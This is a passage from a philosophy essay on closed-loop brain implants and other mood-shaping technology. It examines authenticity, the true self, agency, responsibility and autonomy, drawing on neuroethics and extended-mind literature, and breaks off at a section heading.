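Pugh and colleagues discuss an objection from Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope. Someone who can't work out which of her desires are authentic wants to know before she decides, so it doesn't help to tell her that whatever she wholeheartedly chooses will be authentic. A brain implant makes the problem worse because it can change how she chooses. Mr. B. II approved of his new taste, but he was also much more confident than the man who had agreed to the operation. Anna might approve of her calm at the funeral partly because she is calm.

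### Is it enough to feel like yourself?

Kraemer (2011), in *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant*, treats authenticity as a feeling that people express by saying things like "I feel like myself". She uses this idea to reinterpret the stories of three people with Parkinson's disease from the 2006 study by Schüpbach and colleagues. One was the journalist who no longer recognised herself. Her movement had improved by 75%, but fighting the disease had given her life meaning, and now she had lost interest in her work and family.

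A 48-year-old accountant in the same study felt the opposite. He said he had been "asleep" during his illness and wanted his old life back. His wife, who had looked after him for years, became depressed when he started wanting to go out and meet people. She preferred him as he had been before, "always nice and docile". Kraemer concludes that getting healthier makes some people feel authentic and others feel alienated. She thinks clinicians who described such changes as "social maladjustment" overlooked this.

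Some critics say that "authentic" is just another word for feeling good. Kraemer replies that people can feel like themselves without enjoying it, and can enjoy a state in which they are alienated. The journalist is a plausible example of the first case, since she seems to have felt more like herself when she was more ill.

Kraemer's approach takes patients seriously, but the device's current might produce a feeling of authenticity as easily as any other feeling. Kraemer accepts that other people can reasonably correct someone's view of himself to some degree. The accountant's case shows how difficult this is, because his wife had her own reasons for wanting him docile.

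Observers can also easily misjudge what a patient feels. In a later paper, Kraemer suggested that a man whose stimulation had made him manic might have chosen to keep it on because he felt authentic that way. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it rests on her interpretation of the case rather than anything he said.

Mr. B. seems to have felt at ease with Cash when the current was on and with the Rolling Stones when it was off. If so, both tastes are authentic in Kraemer's sense. That could be right, since people can like different music on different days. But Kraemer's sense of authenticity wouldn't help him choose between two settings if he felt equally like himself on both.

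### Why the better self seems like the true one

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to think someone's behavior reflects his true self when they consider that behavior good. Observers judge what is good by their own moral values, so two people can hear the same story about someone and disagree about his true self.

We should be careful in interpreting patients' reports that deep brain stimulation made them "more themselves", as most of de Haan and colleagues' participants said. Some may have rediscovered how they were before they fell ill. Others may think of how they are now as their real self because they prefer it. Kraemer notes that some patients use "real self" for the person they had always wanted to be. Such reports are important when assessing a treatment, but they aren't evidence that this self existed before it.

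The same tendency could affect families and doctors. One well-known patient developed an interest in gambling after DBS and insisted that this was his real self. Dasgupta and colleagues ask whether anyone would have objected if he had become more thoughtful and loving instead. Probably few people would have, even if the current had caused that change just as suddenly.

None of this shows that the true self is good. Pugh and colleagues point out that it might be bad even if people rarely judge it to be. But a patient can still be right that stimulation helped her express her true self, if she uses the term to mean the parts of herself she most values.

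Nyholm and O'Neill (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Continuity over Time, and the True Self*, defend talk of a true self. They think the debate about deep brain stimulation has paid too much attention to whether a person's life continues smoothly. A woman who has had OCD since childhood might have a more continuous life story if she kept her compulsions, but she might be more herself without them. Talk of a true self lets her say so, and lets her say that she is expressing herself more fully than before, even if she has changed radically.

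In their view, whether a trait is authentic now doesn't depend on its history, so Mr. B.'s decades of listening to the Rolling Stones don't count against the authenticity of his taste for Johnny Cash. Pugh and colleagues object that this leaves too little to check a trait against. If only Mr. B.'s present values matter, he has nothing else to appeal to when someone suspects that the stimulation has changed those values too.

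When a patient's values keep changing, as they can in anorexia, Nyholm and O'Neill suggest that if only one set falls within the range most people regard as reasonable, it should be taken as closer to her true self. Pugh and colleagues worry that doctors could use this to override a patient while claiming to respect who she really is. Newman and colleagues found that people are inclined to see their own values in someone else's true self, which strengthens the worry. If a doctor thinks a patient should eat because she will otherwise die, it would be more honest to say that than to appeal to her true self.

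The two groups have fairly similar views, however. In a reply, *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value: Further Reflections*, Nyholm and O'Neill agree that the idea of a true self has both essentialist and existentialist parts.

### Values that last

Pugh and colleagues think that a person's true self consists of those values and rational beliefs of hers that fit together. She values something if she believes that it is good and that she has reason to pursue it. Her values tend to last longer than many of her desires because she has reasons for them.

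A person's values can still change a great deal, and a change is authentic if it makes sense in light of another value that the person keeps throughout. Pugh and colleagues use the example of Scrooge, who stops being a miser after ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised. The warning changes him only because he already didn't want to die that way. A person could eventually replace all their values through such changes, but not all at once, because each change depends on a value that stays in place.

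This partly answers Erler and Hope. Someone who is unsure about a desire can check it against her other values and how they developed, instead of just deciding. This check helps less if she has two coherent sets of values, one that goes with her illness and one that doesn't. Pugh and colleagues admit they have no easy answer for her.

They also separate traits from values. A 70-year-old man with Parkinson's became hypersexual after DBS and pressed his partner for sex. Afterwards he would be "back to his normal self" and realise that he couldn't control urges he didn't want. Although his urges were inauthentic, his values were intact, so he could still weigh the urges against the relief from his other symptoms. A patient who becomes apathetic is in a worse position, since he may agree to keep the stimulation only because he no longer cares what it has done to him.

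It matters how a device works. Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, distinguish between effects on desire, control and emotion. One implant might weaken a woman's desire to be thin, while another might help her resist it. The second seems less likely to change her values.

Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash's music is closer to a trait than a value, and he doesn't mind having it, so on this account it shouldn't be much of a concern. It even partly fits what he already wanted, if he had hoped to be less afraid and enjoyed songs that suited a less fearful man. That wouldn't explain why he came to love Cash rather than Elvis, but most fans can't fully explain their preferences either.

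Anna's calm would also be fairly harmless on this account if she cared most about giving a good eulogy, but much worse if the implant had made her stop caring whether she grieved. The account seems to miss that people partly learn what they value from what they feel. Anna might not know how much her father meant to her until she found herself crying. If the implant stops her grief, she may keep the same values but lose a way of finding out what they are.

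### When a memory stops hurting

Erler argues that blunting a memory can be inauthentic even when the person's identity survives, because she may no longer respond to something in her past in the way she has reason to.

Suppose Anna once knocked down a cyclist while texting at the wheel, and he still walks with a stick. A device later removes the distress from her memory of the crash while she sleeps. She remembers every detail, and nearly all her other psychological connections are unchanged, so she is clearly the same person. But she now thinks about the crash the way she might think about an old parking fine. She has good reason to feel guilt, and the treatment has made her less able to feel it.

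This argument works better against removing guilt than against removing terror. When someone with PTSD relives an assault while she is safe, her fear doesn't fit her situation, and a calmer memory may fit better. The case of Recher and colleagues' volunteers, who softened memories such as being bullied, is less clear. Some sadness about being bullied may fit, but a victim doesn't owe it to anyone to keep feeling it.

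Matthew Liao and Anders Sandberg concluded that it is acceptable for people to change their own memories as long as they don't harm themselves or others in certain ways and have no duty to keep the memory. Anna might not meet these conditions if a court still needed her evidence, or if she drove less carefully once the crash stopped bothering her. Most of Recher and colleagues' volunteers would probably meet them.

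A change can be acceptable and still be inauthentic. If Anna had pleaded guilty, compensated the cyclist and given up driving years ago, dulling the memory might harm nobody. Erler could still object that she should not be indifferent to what she did. But if guilt had kept her from sleeping for ten years, she would have a strong case for treatment, and a good treatment might leave her some regret.

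### When the device keeps adjusting

In their earlier work, Pugh and colleagues suggested that patients think about changes in their mood and behaviour both with the stimulation on and with it off. This is sensible with an open-loop implant that is safe to switch off. Even then, people can be unsure. Dasgupta and colleagues quote someone who tried to separate herself from her depression and the device, and said, "it blurs to the point where I'm not sure, frankly, who I am".

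A closed-loop implant makes the comparison harder because it can act before a feeling develops. Anna can't compare her calm with the grief she would have felt, since she never felt it. She may not even know whether the implant acted. She could have been calm because it fired, because she was in shock, or because she had done most of her grieving while her father was ill.

Her uncertainty affects each test differently. She can still see that grief would fit, because she knows her father is dead. She can't easily tell whether the calm came from her own character, and if she endorses it, she doesn't know exactly what she is endorsing. She could have endorsed the general arrangement when she agreed to the implant, but that doesn't tell her whether she would have wanted the implant to act that afternoon.

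People without implants often don't know how they would have felt either, but they can sometimes find out. The hungry man who snapped at his wife, for example, could eat a sandwich and see how he feels. Anna could ask her clinic to pause the implant for the funeral, but her depression might come back alongside her grief. That wouldn't show her how she would have grieved if she had never been ill, and she can attend her father's funeral only once, so she couldn't compare her grief with and without the implant.

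A device could also be systematically wrong about which feelings need treatment. Dasgupta and colleagues imagine a user who is angry about racial injustice. If the software learned from people who had never faced such injustice, it might treat his anger as a symptom. He has good reason to be angry, and the device could keep him from noticing how angry he is. Someone who knew what had happened to him might realise before he did that something was missing.

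None of de Haan and colleagues' participants felt alienated by the implant itself, and one compared it to a new hip that its owner forgets is artificial. This is good for patients, but someone who forgets about her device is unlikely to wonder whether it has been shaping her feelings.

Dasgupta and colleagues also suggest that a closed-loop device could adjust itself so that the user never feels alienated. The software might learn from Anna's ratings and drop any setting that makes her say she doesn't feel like herself. This would probably make the implant much more pleasant to live with. But her feeling of being herself would then be poor evidence that her emotions were authentic, because the software would have selected for that feeling. It would help to compare her answers with something the software hadn't trained on, such as a diary from before the operation or an old friend's opinion.

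## Who is acting when an algorithm adjusts the user's mood?

Someone who notices her mood sinking might call a friend, go for a run or let herself be miserable for an evening. If a closed-loop implant lifts her mood before she notices, she doesn't get to choose how to respond. In 2017, Goering, Klein, Dougherty and Widge warned that such devices could bypass people in a process over which they expect some conscious control. People don't expect to control their heartbeat, but they usually think that how they handle their moods is partly up to them.

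In *Being Outside the Decision-Loop* (2021), Michałowska, Kowalczyk and colleagues reply that freedom doesn't require constant control. People tie their shoes and play the piano without deciding on each movement, and these acts are still free because they follow from an earlier free choice. A patient who freely chose an implant can therefore stay free without controlling every pulse. The comparison only partly works. A pianist can hear a wrong note and stop, but the UCSF patient couldn't feel the bursts of current, so she couldn't have noticed one that came at the wrong time.

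### Can a device help someone act?

Goering and her co-authors answered their own worry by appealing to relational agency. *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency* (Goering, Brown and Klein, 2021) develops the idea. On this view, people often need someone to recognise what they are trying to do and help them do it, and a brain device can help in a similar way to a carer.

Not all help supports a person's agency. A man who finishes his wife's sentences, for example, may be speaking for her rather than helping her speak. On the relational view, a device should help its user carry out her own intentions, and she needs the skills to think about how it affects her, adapt to the changes it brings, and listen to what people close to her have noticed. Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020), in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, suggest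 that patients could choose a close caregiver to help with adjustments.

*Identifying Relational Applications of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment Resistant Depression* (2024) describes a stronger claim, that closed-loop DBS doesn't threaten autonomy because autonomy depends on relationships anyway. This inference is hasty because some relationships make people less able to run their own lives. An implant can also make a good relationship worse. One DBS patient said that whenever she felt bad, her family told her to get her settings adjusted. If Anna, the invented patient, were upset that her brother had forgotten her birthday, he could use her implant as an excuse to ignore the complaint.

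It is also unclear how much an implant resembles a helper. Brown thinks a stimulator is less than a fellow agent but more than a prop, and that users sometimes have to negotiate with it. Bluhm and Cabrera (2020), in *Deep brain stimulation and relational agency*, ask what a relationship with a stimulator would involve and how a closed loop might change it. A patient with an open-loop implant can negotiate through her clinician, by trying a setting and asking for a different one. A friend who talks her through a panic can explain what he is doing, and she can tell him to go away. A device that adjusts itself allows none of this unless its designers provide for it.

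Two replies to the 2017 article raise other problems. *Neuroessentialism in discussions about the impact of closed loop technologies* asks for clearer concepts of agency and identity, and points out that patients could benefit from treatment that doesn't need their involvement. Ineichen and Christen (2017), in *Hypo- and Hyperagentic Psychiatric States*, think the article pays too little attention to psychiatric illness itself. This criticism seems fair, because someone too depressed to get out of bed already has little control over her mood, so an implant can take little away, and it may give her far more control over the rest of her life.

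### How much control do patients want?

In 2016, Klein and colleagues used focus groups and interviews to ask 15 people with open-loop DBS for depression or OCD what they thought of closed-loop devices. *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) reports that the participants' opinions varied, but most didn't want sole or main control of the stimulation and preferred to leave the settings to clinicians. They might not be as happy to leave the settings to software, because a patient can ask her psychiatrist why he changed one.

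Merner and colleagues' own study followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease. Before surgery, and again three and six months afterwards, the participants rated how much they wanted to control the settings of their stimulators. The researchers expected them to want more control once they had the device, but they wanted less. Of the 39 whose interviews the researchers analysed, 54% gave reasons before surgery for wanting no control beyond an on/off switch, and 77% did so six months after it. The share who gave reasons for wanting main control fell from 49% to 31%. (Some people gave reasons on both sides.)

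Over the same months, the participants came to feel more in control of their lives. Those whose sense of control grew most tended to lose more of their wish to control the stimulator, although the correlation was weak (r = −0.31). Perhaps many had wanted to control the stimulator only to regain control of their lives. One participant wanted no control because the clinician's programming was "working great", which suggests the wish might return if the treatment stopped working. These patients had open-loop stimulation for a movement disorder, so they might feel differently about software that adjusted their moods.

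Automation doesn't seem to be the main reason people turn down closed-loop DBS. Outram, Muñoz and colleagues (2021), in *Patient, Caregiver, and Decliner Perspectives on Whether to Enroll*, interviewed ten people who had declined to join a trial. Most of their reasons were practical, though some people didn't want to be the first to try a new technology. Eight of the ten had Parkinson's, and none had depression.

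The people who build and test these devices seem more worried. Of the 23 researchers Muñoz and colleagues interviewed, 57% raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One proposed that the device alert the patient when it was about to change the stimulation, so that she could override it. Alerts before every burst wouldn't work with an implant that fires as often as the UCSF patient's. Alerting the patient when the software changes its own rules would be more practical.

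Another researcher said that patients in some trials can switch from adaptive to conventional stimulation at any time. This lets them reject the algorithm without giving up the treatment. Several researchers were more cautious about letting people with OCD adjust stimulation of the brain's reward circuit, because they might overuse it. Too much stimulation there can cause mania, so giving a patient full control of her implant could make her less able to control herself.

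### The case of patient X

Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, imagine patient X, a woman with depression who has an implant in which a self-learning algorithm, rather than the patient, adjusts the stimulation. She knows that the stimulation will change over time. Her doctors tell her that it should stabilise her mood by acting on the serotonin system, like the antidepressants she has tried, and she agrees to this.

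After several months, the software detects the start of a depressive episode and tries a new strategy, stimulating her dopamine reward circuits. X doesn't become depressed, but she feels euphoric, as if she had taken a drug, and she becomes impulsive and less able to control herself.

The UCSF implant could not have done this, because it delivered the same fixed burst each time. Software can also stimulate only where surgeons have placed electrodes. But the UCSF patient's stimulating lead was in an area involved in reward, so an implant for depression might well have electrodes in a suitable place. The main difference with X's implant is that its designers let the software change its strategy.

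Tesink and colleagues argue that X's consent probably didn't cover the new strategy. They compare the implant to a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst but also performs a second procedure without asking. They then ask who has infringed X's right to mental integrity.

Rights like this normally protect people against other moral agents. If flashes of lightning give a man a seizure, they affect his mind but don't infringe his rights. The same is true of a cat that urinates in a water tank and makes someone delirious. Someone who recalls a traumatic memory doesn't normally infringe their own rights either. So the implant infringed X's rights only if it is a moral agent and separate from her.

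Tesink and colleagues assume that the implant is a "minimal" moral agent. They rely on accounts such as that of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, adapts to them and is autonomous, meaning only that nobody else is controlling it. Such a system is a moral agent if its actions have moral consequences, even if it isn't conscious. Tesink and colleagues accept that this is controversial. They also separate infringing a right from being responsible for doing so, so the implant could wrong X even if blaming the implant made no sense.

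### Two agents, one agent or a hybrid?

They consider three ways X and her implant might be related. If X and the implant are separate agents, the implant can interfere with her mind as another person could, and the euphoria may infringe her rights.

X and her implant might instead be one agent. An implant that helps produce most of her moods and decisions may become so involved in her thinking that nobody can separate its contribution from her brain's. Tesink and colleagues quote Walter Glannon's view that sharing control with a device is not fundamentally different from sharing it with one's own unconscious processes. If the implant is part of X, the euphoria infringes her rights no more than a memory that pops into her head.

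Or X and the implant might form a hybrid, sometimes acting separately and sometimes as one agent. The implant could infringe X's rights only while they were acting separately, and it might be hard to tell when that was.

Tesink and colleagues point out a further problem with the hybrid view. Acting together usually requires a joint intention, with each partner aware of what the other intends. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs meet this condition, but Anna and her implant don't when she rings her brother after a burst of current. She doesn't know what the software has just done, and the software has detected a rhythm in her amygdala but has no information about her brother.

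An uncomfortable result of the one-agent view is that people seem to have less protection from a device the more it shapes their minds. Suppose the implant makes X euphoric in its first week, when it is clearly separate from her. It may have infringed her rights. But if it works smoothly for five years, becomes part of her agency, and then produces the same euphoria, she has no complaint against it, although the euphoria is just as unwelcome.

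This does follow if the two have become one agent, but the argument that they have is weak. A bullying husband may influence nearly everything his wife feels and does, and he is still a separate person. Becoming one agent takes more than influence, and philosophers who think minds can extend into tools have proposed further conditions. Glannon's comparison with unconscious processes doesn't settle the matter either. Those processes often respond to what people know and care about, as when they notice their own name across a noisy room. X's software responded to a pattern in her brain and gave her a euphoria she had never asked for. Even if the implant usually acts as part of her, it is hard to believe it did so then.

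X would also lose less than it first appears, because Tesink and colleagues' result concerns only her rights against the implant. Becoming one agent with it might strengthen her rights against everyone else. If the implant is part of her, a company that changes its software without permission is interfering with her, not just with a product she uses. The woman with epilepsy who had to give up her warning device could have made a similar complaint, since she had come to see it as part of herself.

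Doctors would still have good reason to stop the euphoria. If a brain tumour had caused it, nobody would have infringed X's rights, but she would need treatment just as urgently.

### Is the implant really a moral agent?

The cat example is a problem for Tesink and colleagues' assumption. A cat acts without anyone controlling it, interacts with its surroundings, and adapts to them at least as well as an implant does. Its urinating in the tank has morally significant consequences. It therefore seems to be a moral agent by Floridi and Sanders's definition, but Tesink and colleagues use it as an example of something that can't infringe rights because it can't follow moral rules. The implant can't follow moral rules in that sense either. They could reply that an implant has a role in caring for someone, which fits John Sullins's account, which they also discuss. But a guide dog has such a role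 too, and few people would say that it infringed its owner's rights by leading her into a ditch.

In *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, Kellmeyer and colleagues (2016) argued that a device seems to qualify as a moral agent if its machine learning is so complex that even its engineers can't predict what it will do. But unpredictability is poor evidence of moral agency, since nobody can predict next month's weather either, and the weather isn't an agent.

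If the implant isn't a moral agent, somebody may still have infringed X's rights. Tesink and colleagues doubt that it was the designer, whose control shrinks as the software learns, or the doctor, who doesn't choose each adjustment and may find out about it only afterwards. The doctor could switch the device off, but that doesn't make her the infringer. Tesink and colleagues compare her to a nurse who could stop a surgeon from operating without authorisation. The nurse may be complicit if she does nothing, but the surgeon performs the operation.

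These are good reasons to think that no human chose the euphoria. They don't excuse the company, which chose to sell a device that could try treatments nobody had approved. A hospital that let an unqualified stranger treat its patients couldn't defend itself by saying it didn't know what he would do. Tesink and colleagues object that making the software consult a doctor first could dangerously delay treatment in an emergency. That is true, but a fixed limit on the current, or on which electrodes the software may use, would cause no delay.

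Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, discuss the "responsibility gap" that can arise when a user shares control with an algorithm. Two possible remedies are for outsiders to test and license the software, and for the software to explain its decisions afterwards, though a simple explanation of a complex decision could be falsely reassuring. They note that a customer affected by a bank's algorithm can complain to the bank, whereas someone steering a wheelchair with a brain–computer interface is both the algorithm's user and the person it affects. X is also both, but she can still complain to the company and the clinic.

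### Does an induced intention lead to a real action?

Another objection is that X may not really be acting when she does something because of the implant. On the standard philosophical theory, a movement is an action only if an intention causes it in the right way. Suppose a man intends to fire a gun, and the thought makes him so nervous that his finger trembles and pulls the trigger. His intention caused the shot, but he didn't fire on purpose.

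Tesink and colleagues describe a device that gives someone the intention to wave, and the intention then moves her arm in the usual way. The nervous gunman's case doesn't support the view that, because the intention wasn't her own, she didn't really wave. The gunman's case is unusual because something goes wrong between his intention and his movement, and that step works normally when she waves. Only the origin of her intention is unusual, and plenty of ordinary intentions have strange origins too.

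It seems better to say that she did wave but may have had no reason of her own for it. A mood implant usually leaves the user more to decide than this. The current that lifts Anna's mood makes her more likely to call her brother, but she still has to think of him, decide that she wants to speak to him and pick up the phone.

### When is the user responsible?

*Understanding Technology, Changing the World* (2022), an editorial in the journal *NanoEthics*, describes a survey in Germany by Jennifer Schmid and colleagues. The survey found strong support for holding people responsible for what they do through brain–computer interfaces. Users themselves apparently tend to deny responsibility, at least when the action fails or causes harm.

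The users may be making excuses, or they may be right. If a man intends to turn left and his wheelchair goes right, the software has failed to carry out his intention, and he can truthfully say that he didn't mean to hit anyone. Someone with a mood implant usually can't say this. If X gambles away her savings while euphoric, she means to place every bet. She needs a different excuse, such as that she couldn't control herself and couldn't have known this would happen.

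The first time, she may well have that excuse. Her doctors told her to expect something like an antidepressant, and the euphoria weakened her self-control. How far this excuses her depends on how much control she had left. She is partly to blame if she could still have stopped when her husband asked her to. Otherwise she is probably not to blame, though she may still have to repay anyone whose money she lost.

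Suppose the euphoria passes, and her doctors warn her that it could return and ask her to call if it does. A month later it starts again. She recognises it while she can still think clearly, but she doesn't call because she enjoys it. If she then gambles away her sister's money, her loss of control is a much weaker excuse. She is like a driver who takes pills before a long journey, knowing that they make her drowsy. Michałowska and colleagues' point about earlier choices applies here, since a free choice can make someone responsible for what she later does without much control. But she should be responsible only for what she could reasonably have foreseen, so X didn't accept responsibility for everything the implant might lead her to do when she agreed to it.

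Her silence would be easier to excuse if the euphoria came on too fast for her to call while she was still thinking clearly. She might sincerely believe that she had never felt better and that nothing was wrong.

Some facts about the implant wouldn't excuse Anna. If her mood lifts and she lies to her brother to get money from him, it doesn't matter that the implant fired a minute earlier, or that she would have been too depressed to ring him without it. She knew she was lying and could have told the truth. It wouldn't excuse her that the lie felt unlike her either, because agency doesn't depend on the sense of agency. If she rings to apologise instead, she deserves credit for the same reasons.

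A court would benefit more from knowing whether the software had recently changed its stimulation strategy, whether the user's behaviour changed at the same time, and whether that behaviour returned to normal when someone restored the old settings. A record of the stimulation might not help much if the implant fires all day.

Other people can also become responsible as they learn more. If X's husband rings the clinic to say that she is gambling and can't sleep, and nobody checks the implant for three weeks, the clinic deserves much of the blame for what she loses in that time.

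## When does a device's influence undermine autonomy?

People changed their own feelings and memories long before brain implants existed. A teenager plays the same sad song all evening to make the sadness last. A man who is afraid of public speaking has a glass of wine before his speech. A woman writes in her diary about the good days of a holiday, and thirty years later those are the days she remembers. Few people would say that any of them had lost their autonomy, so someone who worries about implants and wristbands has to explain how these devices are different.

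Familiar influences can be harmful too, though. The relative who kept a widow at home used her dead husband's favourite song, and a salesman can do much the same by refilling a customer's glass. If songs and wine can sometimes undermine autonomy, being new or electronic isn't what makes an influence objectionable. Explaining what does requires a theory of autonomy, but it helps to look first at how deeply tools can affect their users.

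### Tools that shape their users

The philosopher Don Ihde described four relations between people and technology. FutureLearn's *Verbeek’s theory of technological mediation*, a course text from the University of Twente, arranges them by how far the technology is from the user. In an embodiment relation, a person experiences the world through a device, such as glasses. In a hermeneutic relation, she reads a device, such as a thermometer. In an alterity relation, she interacts with a device, such as a chatbot, almost as she would with another person. In a background relation, a device such as central heating affects her while she pays it no attention.

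Peter-Paul Verbeek added a relation at each end of this range. In a fusion relation, technology merges with the body, and DBS is a standard example. In an immersion relation, it merges with the surroundings and responds to people, like a hospital bed that detects when a patient gets out. One device can involve several relations. Anna's implant has merged with her body, but she also reads it when she looks at a log of its activity. *Can health technologies be “care optimizers”?* (2026) explains Ihde's related point that a technology can do different things in different settings. A stethoscope helps with diagnosis but can also show who has authority in the room.

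We can't tell whether a device's influence is good just from its relation to its user. A pacemaker is about as close to its user as a device can get, yet few people think it threatens autonomy.

Verbeek (2009), in *Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology*, argues that technologies are never neutral instruments, because they all shape how people experience the world and act in it, a process called technological mediation. One of his examples is the Persuasive Mirror, which uses data about a person's lifestyle to alter the face she sees, as a warning about her health. If she starts drinking less, she still makes the decision, but the mirror has changed how she sees the evenings out that she is giving up. Verbeek holds that such mirrors give direction to people's actions and that the intention behind such an action is partly human and partly technological, though he doesn't think that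 mirrors have aims as people do.

Drawing on Michel Foucault, Verbeek argues that freedom doesn't require the absence of outside influences. People practise freedom, in his account, by understanding how an influence works on them and deciding how to live with it. He describes an experiment in the Dutch city of Tilburg with cars that couldn't go faster than the local speed limit. Most of the drivers came to enjoy a calmer style of driving. In Verbeek's view, they gave up some of their supposed autonomy and got a form of freedom in return.

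Anna could treat her implant this way, for example by noting what she decides on days when her mood has lifted and sleeping on any large purchase. That seems sensible whatever freedom is. But the Tilburg result is weaker support for Verbeek's view than it looks, because people also get used to restrictions that are bad for them, as a prisoner may come to like his routine while he is still confined.

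### If every tool shapes us, can any of them be wrong?

Dorrestijn (2015), in *The Care of Our Hybrid Selves*, describes a worry about this approach. If technology inescapably shapes people, saying that a device shapes them is no longer a criticism of it. Langdon Winner feared that research on technology had lost its critical spirit. Huijer and Smits doubted that ethics would survive the approach without a new moral vocabulary.

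Dorrestijn is not hostile to Verbeek's approach, and Verbeek took the Tilburg example from Dorrestijn's work. But Dorrestijn asks how a morality shaped by technology differs from letting technology rule. He thinks Verbeek presents mediation as an answer when it is the problem that ethics has to deal with. In *The Uses of Reason in Times of Technical Mediation* (2015), he adds that Verbeek's theory tends to reassure people about current developments when it should help them to criticise those developments.

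Ihde and Verbeek study particular technologies and reject Martin Heidegger's idea that modern technology has an essence. *Beyond the means* (2025) argues that this rejection undermines their own normative aims. Going back to Heidegger may not help much here, since we can't use a claim about all modern technology to distinguish a good implant from a bad one.

The worry is only partly fair to Verbeek. He can criticise secrecy, because people can't work out how to live with an influence they don't know about. He also holds designers responsible for the effects of what they build, including side effects. For example, he points out that FoodPhone, a weight-loss service that counted the calories in photographs of people's meals, could make an eating disorder worse.

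Verbeek's view is less helpful against influence that is open but still objectionable. Suppose an employer announces that all staff must wear a wristband that pulses slowly whenever a customer shouts at them, and runs a course on how to get the most out of it. The staff know exactly what it does, and some may come to take pride in their calm. If they have good reason to be angry, something is still wrong, even though they have learned to live with the wristband as Verbeek recommends. To explain what is wrong, he would need an account of which influences people are entitled to refuse. He calls for a public debate about the good life and technology's place in it, but participants would need some standard to argue from.

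### Otto's notebook

Verbeek thinks that people and their tools jointly produce actions. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers go further and argue that tools can be part of a person's mind.

In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down anything important in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and sets off. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if she believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, he believed it before he opened the notebook. Brie Gertler calls this the more contentious half of their argument. In the other half, they claim only that a tool a person always carries, such as a calculator, can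 be part of how she thinks.

One objection is that Otto has to read his notebook while Inga just remembers, but this may not matter much if he trusts the notebook completely and checks it as automatically as other people search their memories. A better objection is that Inga's beliefs work together. If she hears that 53rd Street is closed, she may realise at once that she can't get to the museum, but Otto won't realise this until he looks up the address in his notebook.

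Some philosophers treat this as a question of degree. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) treats thinking as something that can be spread across a person and her tools to varying degrees, depending on factors such as how easily she can reach a tool, how much she trusts it and how closely it fits her. Otto's notebook rates high on all of these factors, while a metro map that a tourist uses for three days rates low. *AI-Mediated Self* similarly places people's relations with AI on a spectrum from separated to merged.

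Colombetti and Roberts (2014) argue in *Extending the extended mind* that emotions, like beliefs, can extend beyond the body, including both lasting dispositions and current feelings. Suppose Otto keeps forgetting that his neighbour cheated him, but he has written a furious account in his notebook and reads it whenever they meet. If an address in the notebook can be part of what he believes, the account might be part of his long-standing resentment. Passing feelings are a harder case because the cause of a feeling isn't automatically part of it. A sad song may make a teenager sadder without being part of the sadness.

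By this standard, Anna's implant is a poor example of extended emotion, even though it is inside her body. The current seems to improve her mood as a cup of coffee might, and the device doesn't record what she feels or why. A mood diary on her phone is a better example because it records what she feels.

The theory matters for autonomy because it changes what counts as tampering with a person. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. Someone who changes an address in Otto's notebook may be altering Otto's memory as well as damaging his property.

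Robert Clowes updated the example with Cloud-Otto, who keeps a list of his favourite places in New York in an app. In the version retold in *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025), the company upgrades the app, and the free version starts to recommend top tourist spots in place of his own list. Cloud-Otto doesn't know this, so he goes where the company sends him and thinks he is returning to places he loves. He has a serious complaint even if the app isn't part of his mind, because he relied on the list to know his own preferences.

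### Steering a life story

A system can affect how people understand their lives without changing any of their records. The title of Osler's *Narrative Railroading* (2024) comes from games in which players can only follow the designer's path. Narrative railroading happens when something narrows the stories people can tell about themselves and pushes them towards particular ones.

Osler draws on the philosopher Peter Goldie, who thought that people turn their past into a story by selecting events, connecting them and giving them emotional colour. A device can affect each step. For example, a phone might gather a woman's old holiday photographs into a collection called "Summer 2017". The couple's arguments are missing because nobody photographed them. After looking at the collection a few times, she may start to blame herself for the end of a relationship that she had good reason to leave.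 This can happen even though every photograph is real and nobody intended to mislead her. Osler adds in her later chapter that if the relationship was abusive, the woman could lose confidence in her own memory of it.

Osler accepts that culture and other people always limit the stories we tell about ourselves. She objects only to overbearing constraints, but she doesn't say precisely how to identify them, and she admits that some railroading may do people good. Someone who meets her step target every day may overestimate her fitness and be happier and more active as a result. Records can also help people tell stories about themselves that illness has made hard to tell. Following work by Bortolan, Osler suggests that a mood tracker could remind a depressed person that her earlier episodes passed. After years of depression, though, the same records might make it harder for her to think of herself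 as a happy person.

People can reject the story a device suggests, but Osler thinks this is difficult when the story comes with numbers. She finds it easy to dismiss her mother's view that she is lazy, and much harder to dismiss a week of missed exercise targets.

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, worry about AI systems that keep full records of conversations their users have mostly forgotten. They imagine an AI financial adviser reminding a user that she regretted her impulsive shopping last January. The reminder may well be accurate, and it may help her, but the company behind the adviser can choose which of her remarks to bring up, and she has no record of her own to show what it left out. Their remedies include giving users equal access to the records and building systems that forget.

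Suppose Anna gets a monthly summary that combines her implant's log with her phone records and shows that she rings her brother more often after stimulation. Even if the summary is accurate, she could be wrong to conclude that she never really liked him, because depression may have kept her from ringing people she loved. The summary shows only one connection out of many, and it is one that a machine can easily count.

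### Three tests of autonomy

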